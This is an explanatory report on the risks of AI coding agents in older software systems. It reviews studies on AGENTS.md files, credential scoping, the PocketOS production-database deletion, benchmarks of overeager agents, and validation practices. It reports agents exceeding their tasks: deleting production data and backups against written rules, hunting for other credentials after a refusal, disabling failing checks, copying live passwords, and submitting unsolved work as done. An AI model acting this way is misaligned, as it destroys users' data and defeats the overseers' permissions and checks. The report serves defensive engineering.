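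| Poor awareness of the codebase | The agent writes a standard algorithm from scratch instead of using a library |
| Poor error handling | A page stays on "Generating…" while the error appears only in a developer's tool |

The failures in codebase awareness are the most relevant here. They increased as the number of files grew, and agents sometimes changed one component but not another that needed the same change. Repeated code also creates new undocumented dependencies. In the example, both copies must change when the service's access token changes, and nothing records this. The study is limited evidence about old systems because the researchers built new applications, and their summary doesn't give a failure rate for each pattern.

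The link with size supports an argument by Ayende, a programmer who works on software meant to last for decades. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* points out that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent can load just the relevant part of a system if the parts are clearly separated, but if everything is mixed together, it either reads a lot of irrelevant code or misses what it needs.

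Agents have an advantage when the information is somewhere in the files, because they can read far more of them than a person would for a single task. Meta (2026) had more than 50 specialised agents read every file of a data pipeline with over 4,100 files. The agents wrote 59 short guides, which raised the share of code modules covered by guides from 5% to 100%, and the project documented more than 50 patterns that were not obvious from the code. However, full coverage means only that every module is covered by a guide. Agents that read files can't record an agreement made by phone, and they can reconstruct the reason for an old design only if someone left traces of it.

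### Whether written guidance helps

One remedy for missing documentation is to write some for the agent. More than 60,000 public projects now include a text file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the project and gives the agent instructions. The agent loads this file when it starts.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. Four combinations of agent and model attempted 138 programming tasks from 12 lesser-known projects without a file, with one the agent had generated, and with one the project's developers had written. The study also tested generated files on 300 tasks from better-known projects. An attempt succeeded if the changed code passed a set of tests. Generated files slightly lowered the average success rate on both sets of tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%, but a difference of that size would appear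 by chance about one time in five. Generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% or more.

The agents followed the files. They used one package-management tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the project's structure did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that an agent could not find elsewhere in the project. A line such as "a nightly script reads this file" would meet that standard and would probably influence an agent, though the many constraint violations on GitHub show that agents do not obey every instruction.

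*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, 17 tasks and 288 test runs. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts without a file and 55.6% with one. Codex succeeded in 58.8% without a file and 56.9% with one. Khatri examined attempts that had narrowly failed and concluded that the cause was design or programming errors rather than missing facts about the project. The sample was small, and Khatri calculated that it would reveal even a 30-percentage-point difference only 57% of the time.

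The files did affect how one agent worked. One project's file warned that its full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt, down from 3.67 without it.

Neither experiment is a good test of whether documentation prevents damage to other systems. Khatri deliberately chose tasks that needed no outside services or credentials, which excludes links like the one to the price-comparison site. Both experiments counted a change as successful if it passed the project's own tests. Khatri leaves open whether a file would help if it contained a fact the agent could not work out for itself, which is the case that matters most for undocumented dependencies.

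### Breaking changes by agents and people

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm to dependent code. The study covered 7,191 pull requests (changes proposed for review before a project accepts them) by agents and 1,402 by people, all for Python projects. A program searched each changed file for possible breaking changes, such as a removed or renamed function, which can stop other code from working. Two of the researchers checked 94 of the program's findings, and each confirmed more than 93% of them.

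| Purpose of the change | Changed files with a possible break, agents | Changed files with a possible break, people |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Better performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than people when they generate code and riskier when they maintain it. But they count performance work as generation, and the agents' rate there was more than four times the human rate. The figures fit a slightly different conclusion, that agents did worse on tasks meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Those tasks are common in old systems and are the most likely to harm an unknown user of the code.

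The comparison has several weaknesses. People and agents worked on different tasks, and the human pull requests were much larger, with roughly 36 analysed files each against 5 for agents. A possible break may also have been harmless, because nobody was using the function or because its author removed it on purpose and warned everyone. The program can also miss harmful changes, because it checks only the form of the code. It would not detect an agent changing 5.90 to 4.90 in a settings file, which is the change that put the wrong price on the comparison site.

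### The chance of meeting one

Even a careful search will miss some dependencies, and the risk from these grows with the size of a change. If 5% of a system's dependencies are undocumented and a change touches ten dependencies, the chance that at least one of the ten is undocumented is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of dependencies that are undocumented and n is the number the change touches.

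| Dependencies touched | If 5% are undocumented | If 1% are undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

The 5% is only an illustration. A company could make its own estimate by randomly sampling connections from its access logs and counting how many are documented, although this would miss connections the logs don't cover. An undocumented dependency also does no harm unless the change affects something the other part relies on.

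The formula holds only if the dependencies are independent, meaning that finding one undocumented dependency doesn't change the chance that the next is undocumented. Often they aren't, since a former employee who left one undocumented script may well have left several on the same server. At one extreme, 5% of the system's components have no documented dependencies and the rest are fully documented. A change that touches ten dependencies of a single component then has only a 5% chance of meeting an undocumented one, but if it does, all ten are undocumented. At the other extreme, the undocumented dependencies are spread so evenly that no change meets more than one, and the chance is ten times 5%, or 50%.

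If each dependency has a 5% chance of being undocumented, the chance that a change touching ten of them involves at least one undocumented dependency is between 5% and 50%. It is about 40% if the gaps in documentation are independent of each other. The average number of undocumented dependencies per change is 0.5 in every case, so when they cluster, fewer changes involve any, but those that do involve more of them. Clustering also makes a company-wide average misleading for any particular job. The risk for a change to a well-kept part of the system may be much lower than 40%, while an agent that finds one forgotten script on an old server should expect to find more there.

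## Setting the limits of what an agent can reach

Because searches miss some dependencies, firms also restrict which parts of a system an agent can reach. An agent that can't access the web shop's live database can't delete the orders there, even if it knows little about them. Telling an agent to "work on staging" doesn't restrict its access, because the instruction doesn't change what the agent's password allows or what the staging server is connected to.

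### Four boundaries that people assume to coincide

An agent's action can cross four boundaries. The task boundary includes what the user asked for and anything the user would plainly accept as part of it. The credential determines which commands a server or database will carry out for the agent. The environment determines whether an action affects a test copy or real customers. Ownership determines which team maintains something and must agree before anyone changes it.

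Different people set these boundaries at different times. In the web shop, an employee typed the task this morning, a colleague issued the password two years ago, a contractor set up staging before that, and the warehouse manager took over the stock list last month. Nobody has compared these boundaries with each other. The table gives one possible failure for each pair.

| Boundaries that differ | What goes wrong in the web shop |
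|---|---|
| Task and credential | The agent only has to change the delivery charge, but its password also allows deletions, and it clears out old orders to make its test easier to read |
| Task and environment | The staff ask for a change to "the test shop", and the agent picks a server named "test" that has taken real orders since a trade fair |
| Task and ownership | The staff ask for a lower total at the checkout, and the agent lowers a tax rate that the accountant maintains |
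| Credential and environment | One password opens both databases, and a command meant for staging empties the live one |
| Credential and ownership | The web team's password also opens the stock list, where the agent "corrects" the negative numbers that the warehouse uses for returned goods |
| Environment and ownership | Staging sends its test emails through the warehouse's mail server, and the agent restarts that server while dispatch notices are going out |

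Of the four, only the credential stops an action automatically in most systems. A database that receives a valid password and a command to delete orders has no information about the agent's task or who looks after the orders. Engineers can also enforce the environment boundary by giving staging its own network and passwords, but in the web shop only a word in a server's name marks that boundary.

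A credential can also be too narrow for the task, so the system refuses the agent's request. This is safe if the agent stops and reports the refusal, but in one of the GitHub reports, an agent responded by searching the developer's computer for other credentials. A narrow credential therefore protects a system only if the agent can't get a broader one.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that an identity (the account a person or program acts under) gets only the permissions its task needs. To change the delivery charge on staging, the agent needs to read the staging server's files, edit one of them, restart the shop software and place a test order. It doesn't need to read customer records, delete a database or log in to the live server.

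Firms rarely apply the rule this strictly to their staff. An employee who runs the shop needs many permissions over a year but only a few on any one day. Granting them all at once saves many requests, and the firm trusts the employee not to use permissions the current work doesn't require.

Deployment scripts often have broad permissions. A script might hold a password that can delete every server, but each time it runs the same twenty or so commands, which somebody wrote and tested. The password's other permissions hardly matter until someone edits the script. An agent with the same password chooses its commands during the job, so it might use any of those permissions.

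One remedy is to give an agent less than its user has. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes such a feature for the company's data-storage service. An administrator sets a ceiling that applies only while an agent is acting for a user. The agent can then do only what both the user's roles and the ceiling permit:

agent's permissions = user's permissions ∩ ceiling

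Suppose a shop employee may read and change both orders and delivery charges, and the ceiling lets agents read everything but change only delivery charges. The employee's agent can then read orders but not change them. If a colleague cannot access orders, the colleague's agent cannot either, because the ceiling never adds permissions.

The difficulty is knowing what access a task needs before the agent starts. Changing a delivery charge requires access to only a few things, but nobody can list in advance what an agent will need to find out why the checkout has become slow, since the cause might be in the database, the network or the payment service. A firm can let the agent read widely and give it permission to make changes once it has found the cause, but then somebody has to be available to grant that permission.

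### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS lost its production database because an agent working on a staging task had a credential that gave it access to much more than staging. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, it was doing routine work in the staging environment when, according to the company's founder, Crane, it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (the disk storage attached to a service) at the hosting company Railway.

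To do this, the agent used a token stored on a developer's machine. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, and Crane writes that there was no warning on Railway's token page that the token could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, who wrote about the incident for Railway, confirms that it had the broadest available scope, covering everything in the customer's account. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

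A single action could destroy both the data and its backups. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and that the backups don't protect against deletion of the volume itself. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. He restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

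Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all its data back. He explains that the request had also marked the backups for deletion, which made them look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case of events like hardware failure.

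When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details from the chatbot itself, and the reply is weak evidence of the cause. There is better evidence that a written rule prohibited destructive commands, since Crane says the reply is consistent with both Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. He concludes that such rules are only advisory for a model and that token systems and APIs have to enforce them.

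### Whether a narrower token would have helped

PocketOS owned the staging volume, the production volume and the token, so the ownership boundary was irrelevant here. The task involved only staging, but the token gave access to the whole account. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided such broad access.

Railway's project tokens work in only one environment of one project. An older version of Railway's *Public API Reference* already lists them, so Crane is partly wrong to write that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that the right scope existed but that the token page didn't make the choice obvious.

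His claim is doubtful too. Railway's *Public API* lists no token that allows some operations and refuses others. If the token was for managing the live service's web addresses, it needed access to production. Even the narrowest suitable token could then probably have deleted the production volume. A staging-only token would have prevented the deletion if the developer's machine held no other token.

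### Railway's 48-hour delay

Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, already had a safeguard against this kind of deletion. In August 2025, Railway announced that a deleted volume would stay recoverable for 48 hours (Railway, 2025). The API had no such delay. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts relied on it to carry out valid commands immediately.

Railway's staff knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer's post from eleven days earlier, describes a similar loss. A database service had two volumes attached at the same place and wouldn't start, so the customer deleted one through the API, but that volume held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour period applied only to deletions in the dashboard. The post doesn't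 mention an agent. The incident suggests that the missing delay was dangerous for anyone who used the API, though agents may use it more often and with less hesitation.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay and also delayed the deletion of backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, attributes the change to this case. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* continued to describe the deletion as permanent, so an agent that consulted the page would have found a warning that overstated the risk.

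### Where press accounts differ

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, which agrees with Crane's post. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The same article later places an event of 23 April one day before the deletion, which implies 24 April.

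The length of the disruption is also uncertain. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Crane's figure of more than 30 hours was how much time had passed when he wrote. By then his customers were working again, but with three months of data missing, and the full recovery came later.

Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that PocketOS used the agent against live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. This and Crane's account of a staging task can both be true despite the apparent contradiction, since Crane describes the task and Jacobs describes what the credential could reach.

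### How often agents exceed a harmless task

Nobody had told the PocketOS agent to delete anything. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents go beyond a harmless request in this way. The researchers call an action overeager if the request didn't authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and the action changed something or read a file that they had marked as sensitive. Actions that the agent only planned don't count.

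In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking file with the only copy of the production passwords. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. A test that checked whether the agent had finished the job would have counted this as a success, because the rubbish was gone.

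The researchers produced 500 scenarios by varying the wording, the files and the clarity of the limits in a smaller set written by experts. They checked each scenario with three scripted patterns of behaviour, from cautious to overeager, and kept it only if the task could be finished without breaking any rules and the cautious script broke fewer rules than the overeager one. They then ran four coding agents with six models, though not in every combination, about 7,500 times in total. They judged each run by applying a fixed set of rules to the commands, the agent's other tool calls and copies of the files from before and after.

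A separate test used Claude Code with three models on 76 scenarios and compared each request with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the paragraph | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 | 13 of 76 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 76 | 16 of 76 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 | 12 of 76 |

Qu and colleagues' lesson for test designers is that stating a limit hides how badly an agent infers an unstated one. The result also suggests that users should state the limit, since doing so takes only a paragraph. The benefit may be smaller than the table implies. When the researchers also varied four other features of the scenarios, the difference for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The small test was also unstable. A repeat with MiniMax-M2.7 gave 5 overeager runs without the paragraph, compared with 16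 the first time.

On average, 10.8% of runs in the main set were flagged as overeager, which is probably somewhat too high. A person re-examined 50 runs and agreed with about three-quarters of the rules' flags, although all the false flags came from a single type of scenario. The agents also ran without the automatic permission checks that some of them offer, which might have blocked some of the actions.

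*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents for 24 types of overreach and adapts to each agent. Every combination of agent and model gets at least 15 runs of each type, and the remaining runs go mostly to situations in which that combination has already overreached. The test also adds one or two small nudges to each scenario, such as an extra sentence in the request. Agents overreached in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, with rates ranging from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

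These percentages show how often a test can provoke overreach, as the researchers acknowledge, and everyday work would produce a lower rate. They are also a poor basis for choosing an agent, because the two tests ranked the four agents very differently when they all ran Sonnet 4.6, the only model that all four used in the same version in both studies.

| Agent, running Sonnet 4.6 | Overeager runs, 500 fixed scenarios | Overeager runs, SNARE |
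|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

The researchers in the earlier study attributed OpenHands's low rate to its habit of asking before it continues. That explanation looks less convincing now that the agent has come last in a similar test. Part of the reversal may come from how SNARE counts overreach. It includes any unrequested new or missing file, even one the user wouldn't have minded, so an agent that leaves working files behind scores badly.

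Both studies found that the agent program, the software around the model, matters a great deal. In SNARE, the choice of agent program accounted for 56% of the explained variation between combinations of program and model, the choice of model for 21%, and the pairing for the rest. A firm that replaces its agent program but keeps the same model should therefore test the new program before giving it the old one's permissions.

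### Resources without a clear owner

A firm can look up what a credential permits, but it may have no record of who owns a resource. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) compares ordinary software teams, where the people who wrote a feature own its code, faults and repairs, with teams that rely heavily on agents. When an agent causes harm, responsibility might lie with the model, the person who wrote the instructions, the team that maintains the tool or the manager who approved the agent.

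In the case of the agent that lowered the tax rate to reduce the checkout total, the web team had asked only for a lower total, and the accountant who maintains the rate never heard about the request. The supplier of the checkout software gave its tool permission to change tax rates, and a manager approved the agent without seeing a list of its tools. Each of them can reasonably blame somebody else, and the shop will keep charging too little tax until one of them takes responsibility for correcting the rate.

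Iyer argues that the worst failures occur between teams, when one team's uncertain result enters another team's system as an exact figure. A real example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that didn't involve an AI agent. It averaged each person's income over time, treated the average as what they had earned each fortnight, and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts.

The proposed remedy is to name an owner for the connections between the parts of a system as well as for the parts themselves. Someone should be responsible for what each tool may do, someone for the whole chain of actions in an agent's job, and someone for each point where one team's results enter another team's system. Teams should also agree in advance how to reverse a change that another team has already acted on. In the web shop, for example, the accountant might already have filed a tax return with the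 wrong figures.

This framework is conceptual, and Iyer calls its results "derived rather than observed". Iyer wrote failure scenarios and scored how well each kind of team described in the paper would detect, contain and report them. Iyer reports that the main finding disappears without the assumption that teams relying on agents have no named owners for these borders, so the paper can't show how common the gap is. Its list of things that need an owner is still useful to a firm about to issue a credential. The firm can name an owner for everything the credential would open, and withhold access to anything for which it can't find one.

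### What each limit blocks and what it still allows

Every limit on an agent also prevents some useful work. The table covers four common ones.

| Limit | Work it blocks | Mistakes it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for the agent | Jobs that need the employee's own rights, such as approving a refund | Any mistake within the new account's permissions, such as a wrong delivery charge |
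| A short-lived credential | Jobs that outlast it, such as copying a large database overnight | Any mistake the agent makes before it expires |
| Read-only access by default | All changes, until a person grants more access or makes the change by hand | Copying customer data to the wrong place, or slowing the live shop with a heavy search |
| Delayed deletion | Freeing storage at once, or immediately erasing a customer's data on request | Overwriting data, emptying a table, or a deletion that nobody notices in time |

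A separate account makes an agent's actions easy to find in the logs and lets the firm withdraw the agent's access without locking out an employee. Hosting companies don't always make this convenient. Railway offers a connection for agents that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI programs to other services. According to Railway, the connection by default reuses the login of the person who sets it up. *Railway MCP* adds that the connection doesn't accept project tokens, because Railway needs a user's identity for billing and for its records of who did what. Customers therefore can't use the narrowest token with this connection.

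Another sign-in method for the same connection lets the user choose which projects, or groups of projects, the agent may enter. This is much narrower than access to a whole account, but a Railway project can contain both staging and production, so choosing a project doesn't necessarily separate them. *Railway MCP* tells users to review the actions that the model requests, and the confirmation prompt before a destructive action appears only if the user's own program supports it. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection in writing that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

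Making credentials expire quickly mainly reduces the risk from forgotten ones. If the PocketOS token had expired an hour after its creation, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But if somebody had issued a fresh one-hour token with the same permissions for the staging task, the agent could still have made the deletion, which took nine seconds.

Read-only access prevents the most damage but also blocks the most work. The agent can still investigate a fault and propose a change for a person to apply, but it can also expose what it reads. In one SNARE scenario, a user asks an agent to move an old database to a new layout, and all four agents shown copied live production credentials from a nearby settings file into their output. An agent with read-only access could do the same if it could read that file, so a read-only account should not have access to stored passwords.

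Some services don't offer read-only tokens. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* (summer 2026), Railway customer dimau asked for one for an agent. The accepted answer was that Railway has none and that the customer should instruct the agent to ask before changing anything in production. PocketOS had similar instructions in place.

Delayed deletion is the only one of the four limits that would have helped antjanlaban. That customer owned both volumes, had permission to delete either and meant to delete one, so the mistake crossed none of the four boundaries. However, the delay protects only against the deletion of a whole volume. When muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after accidentally replacing a volume, the reply explained that the 48-hour period covers deleting a volume but not wiping it. The customer in *Volume data loss* found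 empty tables inside an otherwise intact volume, and an automated reply from Railway said that it had no snapshots to restore them from. The delay therefore wouldn't protect the web shop from an agent that empties the orders table, which does as much harm as deleting the volume.

Limits on the agent's account can also fail when the agent works through another program. In one version of the delivery task, the shop software on the staging server holds the password to the production database. An agent whose account opens only the staging server can still change the delivery charge on the shop's settings page there, and the software then uses its own password to make the same change in the production database. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* likewise found that permission limits didn't stop agents from confusing staging with production. The web shop has to give staging its own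 database and password, and check that the staging server can no longer log in to the production database.

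## Checking actions before and after they run

Permissions determine which commands an agent can run, but an agent can still make mistakes with the commands it is allowed to run. Validation is meant to catch these mistakes and usually involves four checks. Before the change, a person or program confirms which system the command will affect and previews what it will do. Automated tests then run on the changed software, and the last check is of the live system's state.

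Any of these can pass a change that nobody wants. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) calls this a "false acceptance" and attributes it to written requirements that omit something people wanted, or to checks that assume conditions different from those in the live system. The web shop's wrong foreign delivery charge got through because the requirements didn't include keeping foreign charges the same. A change that works with 50 test orders on staging but takes too long with two million real ones would get through because the test conditions were unrealistic. More realistic test data would expose the slow change, but catching the wrong charge would still require somebody to state the right one.

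### Confirming the target

A command can be correct and still run on the wrong system. The AI Incident Database records a developer's report about a coding agent, running Claude Opus 5, that was repairing the database layout of a personal project. The developer had given the agent access to production. The agent used a Prisma command that compares two versions of a layout and needs a disposable database to do so. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

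*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma, explains why this could happen: older versions of the tool wipe the scratch database at the start of every run without asking, because it is supposed to contain nothing of value. Checking that the address belonged to a scratch database would have prevented the loss.

A system's name is weak evidence of which system it is, since a server called "test" may be taking real orders. Checking for something that only the right system contains is safer. The web shop's staff could add a record to the staging database that identifies it as staging, and have every script read that record before making a change, using the same connection for both. They would have to correct the record whenever they copied one database over the other.

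Prisma 8, which Madden is promoting, stores a marker in each database that records the version of its layout. Each planned layout change specifies its starting version, and the tool won't run the change on a database at any other version. Madden writes that this stops a change when a settings file points to the wrong database, but it does so only if the two databases are at different versions. Staging and production often have the same layout just after a deployment, so the marker would then match both.

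An employee usually opens one database and works in it for a while. An agent may open a new connection for each command and take the address from a different file each time, so checking the target at the start of the job isn't enough. The target can also change during the job, as it did in the DataTalks.Club case when the agent unpacked the archive. The check therefore has to run with every command that changes something. It still would not catch the wrong foreign charge, because the agent entered that on the server the staff intended.

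### Previewing the change

A preview, such as Terraform's plan, lists what a command would do. It is good at revealing unexpected deletions and changes of the wrong size. In the DataTalks.Club case, the unexpectedly long first plan was the earliest sign that something was wrong.

A preview is much less useful when a wrong change has the expected form. The wrong foreign charge would appear as one edited line, just as the right one would. Effects outside the tool's records don't appear, so a preview of the settings file would not show the price-comparison site. Preparing the preview also has to be harmless. The agent that lost 22 tables was only comparing layouts, which is a normal step in preparing a preview. Prisma 8 makes this comparison from two stored descriptions, without connecting to a database.

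Many previews end with a warning and a question, on the assumption that a person is at the keyboard. Madden blames this design for the 87 deleted tables mentioned earlier, and adds that nothing in the tool checked which database the settings file pointed to. When nobody is there to answer, tools of this kind stop with an error message that includes instructions for continuing without an answer. An agent trying to get the command to finish is likely to follow those instructions.

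Madden's criticism of the warning is sound, although his account of the 87 tables is short and he has a product to sell. A warning helps because the person who reads it may know that the database holds real customers' data. An agent that answers the warning itself brings no knowledge beyond what it had when it chose the command. People didn't always heed such warnings either. Older versions of Prisma suggested wiping the database whenever it got into a state the tool couldn't handle, and Madden says people accepted the suggestion and lost their data.

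In unattended runs, Prisma 8 refuses any direct update to a development database that would destroy data, and returns a list of the operations responsible. Somebody can then accept the listed operations, but cannot give general permission to destroy data. The tool also labels each operation in a plan as additive, widening, data or destructive. The web shop could use these labels in a script that allows additions and holds every deletion for an employee. The staff would set this rule in advance, so the agent would not be asked to decide. Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent that has the database password from connecting directly and running any command.

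A script of this kind needs a more detailed result than pass or fail. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives the example of Terraform's plan command, which can return three different codes, so the program that called it can distinguish "succeeded with changes" from "failed". But a plan to add a server and a plan to delete a database both return the code for "succeeded with changes", so the script also has to read the plan.

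### Checks that go stale

A preview describes the system as it was when the preview ran. Suppose the agent previews the cut from 5.90 to 4.90 at nine o'clock and the manager approves it at eleven. In between, a colleague raises the charge to 6.50 because the courier has put up its prices. The agent then makes the approved cut and undoes the colleague's change.

The same kind of fault caused a large outage at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in October 2025, in ordinary automation with no AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains it. DynamoDB is a database service that customers' programs reach by name. DNS, the internet's directory, translates the name into the addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan assigning machines to names. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans, one name after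 another. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

On the evening of 19 October, one Enactor passed this check and then met unusually long delays. While it worked slowly through the names, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of these everywhere and began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached the main name for the Northern Virginia region and replaced the new plan with its old one, because its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed all the addresses for that name. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

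The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had found the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored the directory at 2:25 a.m., but resulting problems in other AWS services continued until the following afternoon. AWS turned off the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

Two more checks would probably have prevented the outage. The slow Enactor could have compared the plans again before updating each name, and the clean-up, which deleted plans by age, could have checked whether a plan was in use. Repeating a check shortens the gap between the check and the action but doesn't remove it. A database can remove it by testing a condition and making the change in one indivisible step. For example, the web shop's agent could send the command "set the charge to 4.90 if it is still 5.90". After the colleague's increase, this command would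 change nothing, and the agent would have to look again. The condition covers only what it tests, so it wouldn't help if the colleague had left the charge alone but promised a customer free delivery.

Approvals can also carry conditions. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Loop Engineering* how their company, MewDesign, uses agents to plan, write, review and release changes to its design software. A person's approval for a test release applies to one exact version of the code and works only once. In one case, a further review produced a new version after the company had tested and approved the previous one, so the old approval and test results no longer counted. About an hour later, the reviewing agent found that the automatic checks on the new version still referred to an earlier state of the code it would be merged into. The agent stopped instead of counting those checks as passed.

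This is one episode at one company, reported by its own staff, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it fails. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that another program could still make a change after their system reads the current version and before it records the result.

Using agents can make it more or less likely that a value changes between the check and the update. An agent that checks a value and updates it a second later leaves less time for another change than an employee who goes to lunch in between. But a job that waits overnight for approval leaves more time, and if ten agents edit the same settings, more changes will happen during each wait.

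### Running automated tests

Automated tests run the changed software and compare the results with expected ones. They are fast, can run after every edit, and are good at catching damage to anything that has a test. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that when an agent's tests pass, the record may not show whether they exercised the behaviour that mattered.

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with the judgements of the people responsible for the software in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, in which a patch (a proposed change to the code) counts as a solution if it passes the tests. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, without being told who or what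 had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one into the project.

The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency. When it showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers.

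The rejected half includes patches that worked. Maintainers rejected some because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The result therefore doesn't estimate how many test-passing changes would damage a live system. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the whole collection "Flawed". Even so, passing such tests is a weaker standard than acceptance by someone who knows the software.

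Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a test written to confirm a particular change may reject a different but equally correct solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. Overly strict tests mostly waste time, but they also give an agent a reason to disable them, and some agents in the GitHub reports did disable checks.

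A job marked as a success may not have done the work at all. *Loop Engineering: Building Blocks, Adoption, and Impact* (2026) found automatic jobs on GitHub that ended successfully although they had skipped the step that was supposed to run the agent. Jarmak recommends confirming that a check ran, and that it ran on the version in question. In one set of trials she cites, a model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

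Tests are also a weaker check when the agent writes them itself, as it often does. If an agent takes "the delivery charge" to mean the charge for every country, it will write a test that expects 4.90 for a foreign address, and the test will pass. *Bounded Loops* describes designs in which a second agent checks the work without seeing the first agent's conversation, so that it can't pick up the first agent's assumptions from it. But the second agent still reads the same ambiguous request and may misread it in the same way.

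The number of changes matters too. Suppose 2% of the web shop's changes are faulty and its tests catch 80% of the faults. If an agent then lets the shop make ten times as many changes and both rates stay the same, ten times as many faults will get past the tests.

| | 200 changes a week | 2,000 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 4 | 40 |
| Faults that the tests catch | 3.2 | 32 |
| Faults that reach customers | 0.8 | 8 |

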